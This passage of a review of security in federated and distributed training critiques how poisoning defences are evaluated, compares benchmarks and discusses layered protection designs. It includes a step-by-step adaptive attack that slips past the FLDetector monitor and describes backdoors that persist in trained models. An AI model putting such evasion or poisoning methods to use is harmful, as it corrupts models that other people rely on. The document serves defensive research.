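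Methods such as zero-knowledge proofs, inspection by several servers, or an aggregator in a TEE can get around the conflict. They make it possible to combine defences but usually need a lot of resources, so the conflict is partly a resource problem. Chen and colleagues attribute the slow adoption of defences to complexity, computing demands and the need for extra infrastructure. Their explanation is plausible, and TrustDDL's running times support it, but they don't report asking any platform's developers.

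Computational overhead is also an incomplete explanation. Some protections have become much faster. Allaart and colleagues record a 93-fold speedup for BatchCrypt, which encrypts gradients in batches, over the encryption in WeBank's FATE platform. Norm-bounding takes little more computation than averaging, so overhead can hardly explain its absence. It may also be more common than the comparison of platforms suggests, because nine of the 11 platforms without a listed poisoning defence offer differential privacy, and their operators may already be clipping updates for that purpose.

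### Security as the operator's responsibility

The developers of Ray and PyTorch expect the operator to secure the network. They have a fair argument, because they can't know whether a general library will run in a locked data centre, across ten hospitals or on strangers' machines. A defence framework needs a threat model, and perhaps only the operator knows enough to write one.

A developer can still supply safe defaults and parts that work together. Ray's gradual move to token authentication shows that its developers now accept some of this responsibility, and Red Hat's platform configures isolation and authentication for its customers. A company that controls the whole installation can do more than the developer of one component, but it has less reason to publish its design or let outsiders test it.

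### How weak tests hide failures

Researchers may also believe a component is sound because the test was too easy. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 50 prominent papers on defences against poisoning in federated learning and found six common weaknesses in their experiments.

| Practice | Share of the 50 papers | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on MNIST | About 30% | Defences look stronger |
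| Giving all clients similar data | About 50% | Defences look stronger |
| Using a slow training method | About 40% | Attacks look stronger |
| Leaving out federations of many devices | 76% | Attacks may look stronger, and defences that need every client in every round look more practical |
| Relying on simple attacks | About 40% | Defences look stronger |
| Giving no results for individual clients | 96% | Readers can't see which clients the model fails |

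MNIST is a poor test of a defence because its digits are easy to classify. When Khan and colleagues made a fifth of the clients malicious and used an attack tailored to the trimmed mean defence, accuracy on MNIST fell only from 98% to 96%, while the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 50%. A researcher who tested the trimmed mean only on MNIST might credit the defence with robustness that came from the easy data.

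How researchers divide a dataset among clients also matters. One common method sorts clients into groups and gives each group mostly one class of image, so clients in the same group have nearly the same data. Another draws each client's mixture of classes at random from a Dirichlet distribution. Clients then differ more in both their classes and how much data they have, which resembles real collections more closely.

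Khan and colleagues compared the two methods on Fashion-MNIST, setting each to divide the data very unevenly. Without an attack, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with the grouped clients and 86% with the Dirichlet ones. Under the same attack, accuracy was 75% with the grouped clients and 59% with the Dirichlet ones. A stronger attack, which used a new direction in every round, reduced accuracy with the Dirichlet clients to 51%. With the same defence and images, a paper could therefore report a loss of 9 or 35 percentage points, depending on choices of data division and attack that many readers would overlook.

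Some common training choices make defence harder. In one earlier experiment, each client sent a single gradient per round, training on MNIST took 2,000 rounds, and an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. When Khan and colleagues let clients take many training steps before sending an update, training took only 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy by only two percentage points because the attackers had less time to do damage.

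### Attacks adapted to the defence

The most serious weakness is probably testing a defence only against attackers who know nothing about it. FLDetector, for example, tries to identify malicious clients by inconsistencies in their updates. The server predicts each client's next update from its previous one, correcting for changes in the shared model. It then measures the distance between the predicted and actual updates and removes the group of clients with the larger distances.

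An attacker who knows this can make the same prediction and send an update slightly different from it. Suppose the attacker last sent 5, the correction is zero, and honest updates usually lie about 0.6 from their predictions. The attacker can send 4.4. The server's next prediction then starts from 4.4, so the attacker can send 3.8, and after ten such steps it is sending −1 without ever having been less consistent than an honest client.

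Khan and colleagues built an attack on this principle. In their earlier tests without it, FLDetector had found every malicious client on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and removed no honest ones. When a fifth of the clients used the adapted attack and training used the faster method, FLDetector missed every attacker on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, it missed two-thirds of the attackers and removed 17% of the honest clients. On FEMNIST, whose handwriting comes from real individuals, it had failed even without the adapted attack.

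The attackers in most of these experiments could see the honest clients' updates. Chen and colleagues consider this unrealistic, partly because an attacker who waits to see the other updates may miss the deadline for sending its own. The results are therefore closer to a worst case than to a forecast. They are still a fair objection to a claim of robustness, since a defender can't rely on attackers being unable to see those updates.

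A simple attack can still be effective, though. Dang and colleagues cite tests of centred clipping, a rule that limits how far an update can lie from a reference point. The tests used CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the clients malicious. Under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the model reached 78.5% accuracy when clients had similar data and 59.3% when they didn't. When attackers merely reversed the signs of their updates, accuracy fell to 10% in both cases, no better than guessing. A good test would therefore include both simple and adapted attacks.

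### Errors that pass between defences

Another of Khan and colleagues' experiments tested two defences that depend on each other, which is rare in this literature. FedRecover tries to repair a poisoned model after training. The server stores the updates from every round, removes the malicious clients and estimates what the honest ones would have sent without the attack, so that they don't have to repeat all their work. To identify which clients to remove, the server needs a detector such as FLDetector.

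On FEMNIST, a model trained without an attack reached 82% accuracy. When the detector missed 30% of the malicious clients and removed 30% of the honest ones, FedRecover restored the model to only 67%. Doubling the number of initial rounds in which clients sent real updates raised this to 70%. Testing FedRecover only with perfect detection would not have revealed how much it depends on the detector.

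A defence can work as described and still be less useful than a simpler procedure. The study also compared FedRecover with retraining from scratch with only honest clients. Given the same number of rounds of real client updates, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy in one test, while retraining reached about 80%. Storing the old updates took about 200 gigabytes in an MNIST experiment.

A single accuracy figure can hide a failure too. Khan and colleagues removed 90% of the examples from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and left the tenth intact. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, better than the 43% they measured with balanced data. But accuracy averaged across the ten classes was only 27%, because the model was mostly recognising the common class.

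### Tests that exaggerate the danger

Chen and colleagues conclude instead that unrealistic tests often make attacks look more dangerous than they are. Earlier researchers commonly put a fixed number of attackers in every round and gave all clients equally good devices and connections. Chen and colleagues chose ten of 100 clients at random in each round, varied the devices and connections, and measured how often a backdoor worked over the last tenth of training, not just in the final round.

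Several backdoors that had worked almost everywhere under ideal conditions became unreliable. One succeeded on a dataset of shopping records with a particular number of attackers, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed with that same number, so an operator would have noticed. Other backdoors remained effective, especially on photographs, film reviews and news articles.

One of their calculations understates the chance of an attack lasting five rounds. They put it at 1 in 100,000 when the server selects 10% of clients each time, but that is the chance for one particular client. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, which is within the range they call practical, the chance that at least one takes part in each of five successive rounds is about 13%.

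The preprint's "practical" conditions are also open to question. They allow attackers to control 1% to 10% of clients, while Shejwalkar and colleagues consider 0.1% the realistic maximum in a large federation of phones. But they also divide the data less unevenly than the settings that Dang and colleagues call highly skewed. The preprint tests no defences and omits its incomplete results on untargeted attacks. It gives good reason to distrust simple measures of danger, but it doesn't show that plain averaging is safe.

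Khan and colleagues' larger test is more reassuring about untargeted attacks. They trained a language model on posts from more than 300,000 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, and selected 50 users per round. Plain averaging showed no loss when fewer than 2% of the users were malicious. Two of the five researchers had also worked on Shejwalkar and colleagues' study, so the test usefully extends that work but does not independently confirm it.

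### Recent benchmarks

Researchers keep testing on old datasets partly because they need to compare their results with earlier ones. *TinyGuard* (2026), which presents a lightweight defence for federated learning, uses only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and cites direct comparison with earlier methods as a reason. This is sensible for one paper, but the field will never move to harder data if every paper does the same.

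Shared benchmarks could break this habit. *BackDFL* (2026) tests backdoors in federated learning without a central server on seven datasets, including one of human movement, and includes attacks that adapt to defences. However, it assumes that defences leave clients' local training unchanged, and excludes two that do not. A framework that protected both training and aggregation would not fit this assumption either.

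Benchmarks that cover several kinds of attack are also fairly new. According to *SoK* (2025), researchers often evaluate defences against false updates separately from defences against false data, even though an attacker could use either. FedSecurity, a testing tool in Dang and colleagues' comparison, covers data reconstruction as well as poisoning. But the comparison lists only accuracy and loss as the tool's reported results, and neither measures how much private data an attacker has recovered.

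### Whether anyone needs a complete framework

Complete defence frameworks may be few because demand for them is low. Dang and colleagues note that conventional distributed training often takes place within one organisation, and an operator that owns all the machines has little use for Krum or stakes. Even in federated learning, Chen and colleagues advise companies to measure their own risk before adopting heavy defences. Neither group provides evidence of what operators have asked for, so this explanation is an inference.

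The ShadowRay campaigns, which hit organisations running their own clusters, are better evidence of demand for safe defaults than for a new framework. Those organisations mainly needed authentication or a closed network, neither of which requires new research. But low demand is a poor explanation for the shortage in open networks, whose organisers can't assume honest workers and would benefit most from defences that work together.

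### Layered proposals and official catalogues

Dang and colleagues propose layers of protection for learning across small devices, local gateways and cloud servers, rather than a finished framework. Devices would run light checks and prove their identity. Gateways would screen unusual updates and limit traffic. Servers would combine the updates, track privacy losses and record where each model came from. Operators could return to an earlier model if something went wrong. The proposal covers many of the attack surfaces of distributed training in general, but unevenly.

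| Surface | Protection that Dang and colleagues recommend | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Job control | Access control and authenticated interfaces | Little about limiting what an authorised job can do |
| Messages between machines | Encryption, signed updates and checks for replayed messages | An authorised client can still send a false update |
| Updates | Robust aggregation, clipping, secure aggregation and differential privacy | Some of these obstruct one another |
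| Activations | General methods for hiding intermediate values | No specific check for false activations |
| Stored weights | Signed checkpoints, watermarks and a way to restore earlier versions | A watermark can help to prove theft but can't prevent it |
| Hardware | TEEs and attestation | The owner may be able to attack the hardware physically |

Dang and colleagues did not build or test this design as one system. They also leave the hardest choice to the operator. For security monitoring across organisations, for example, they recommend both robust aggregation and secure aggregation "where compatible", but do not specify which versions of the two are compatible.

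Their advice for particular settings is closer to something engineers could test. For healthcare, they suggest secure aggregation that tolerates missing devices, a stated privacy limit, attestation for managed machines, and checks that the model works equally well for different patients. A small group of hospitals could build this combination and test it by attacking the whole system, although it would still need a defence against poisoned data that works when updates are hidden.

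Two official records, MITRE's entry on ShadowRay and CISA's listing of a flaw in Ray, concern job control, but neither contains a design that an engineer could build. They could still help a framework's designers choose realistic attacks to test against, particularly attacks on the surrounding software, which experiments on aggregation usually leave out.
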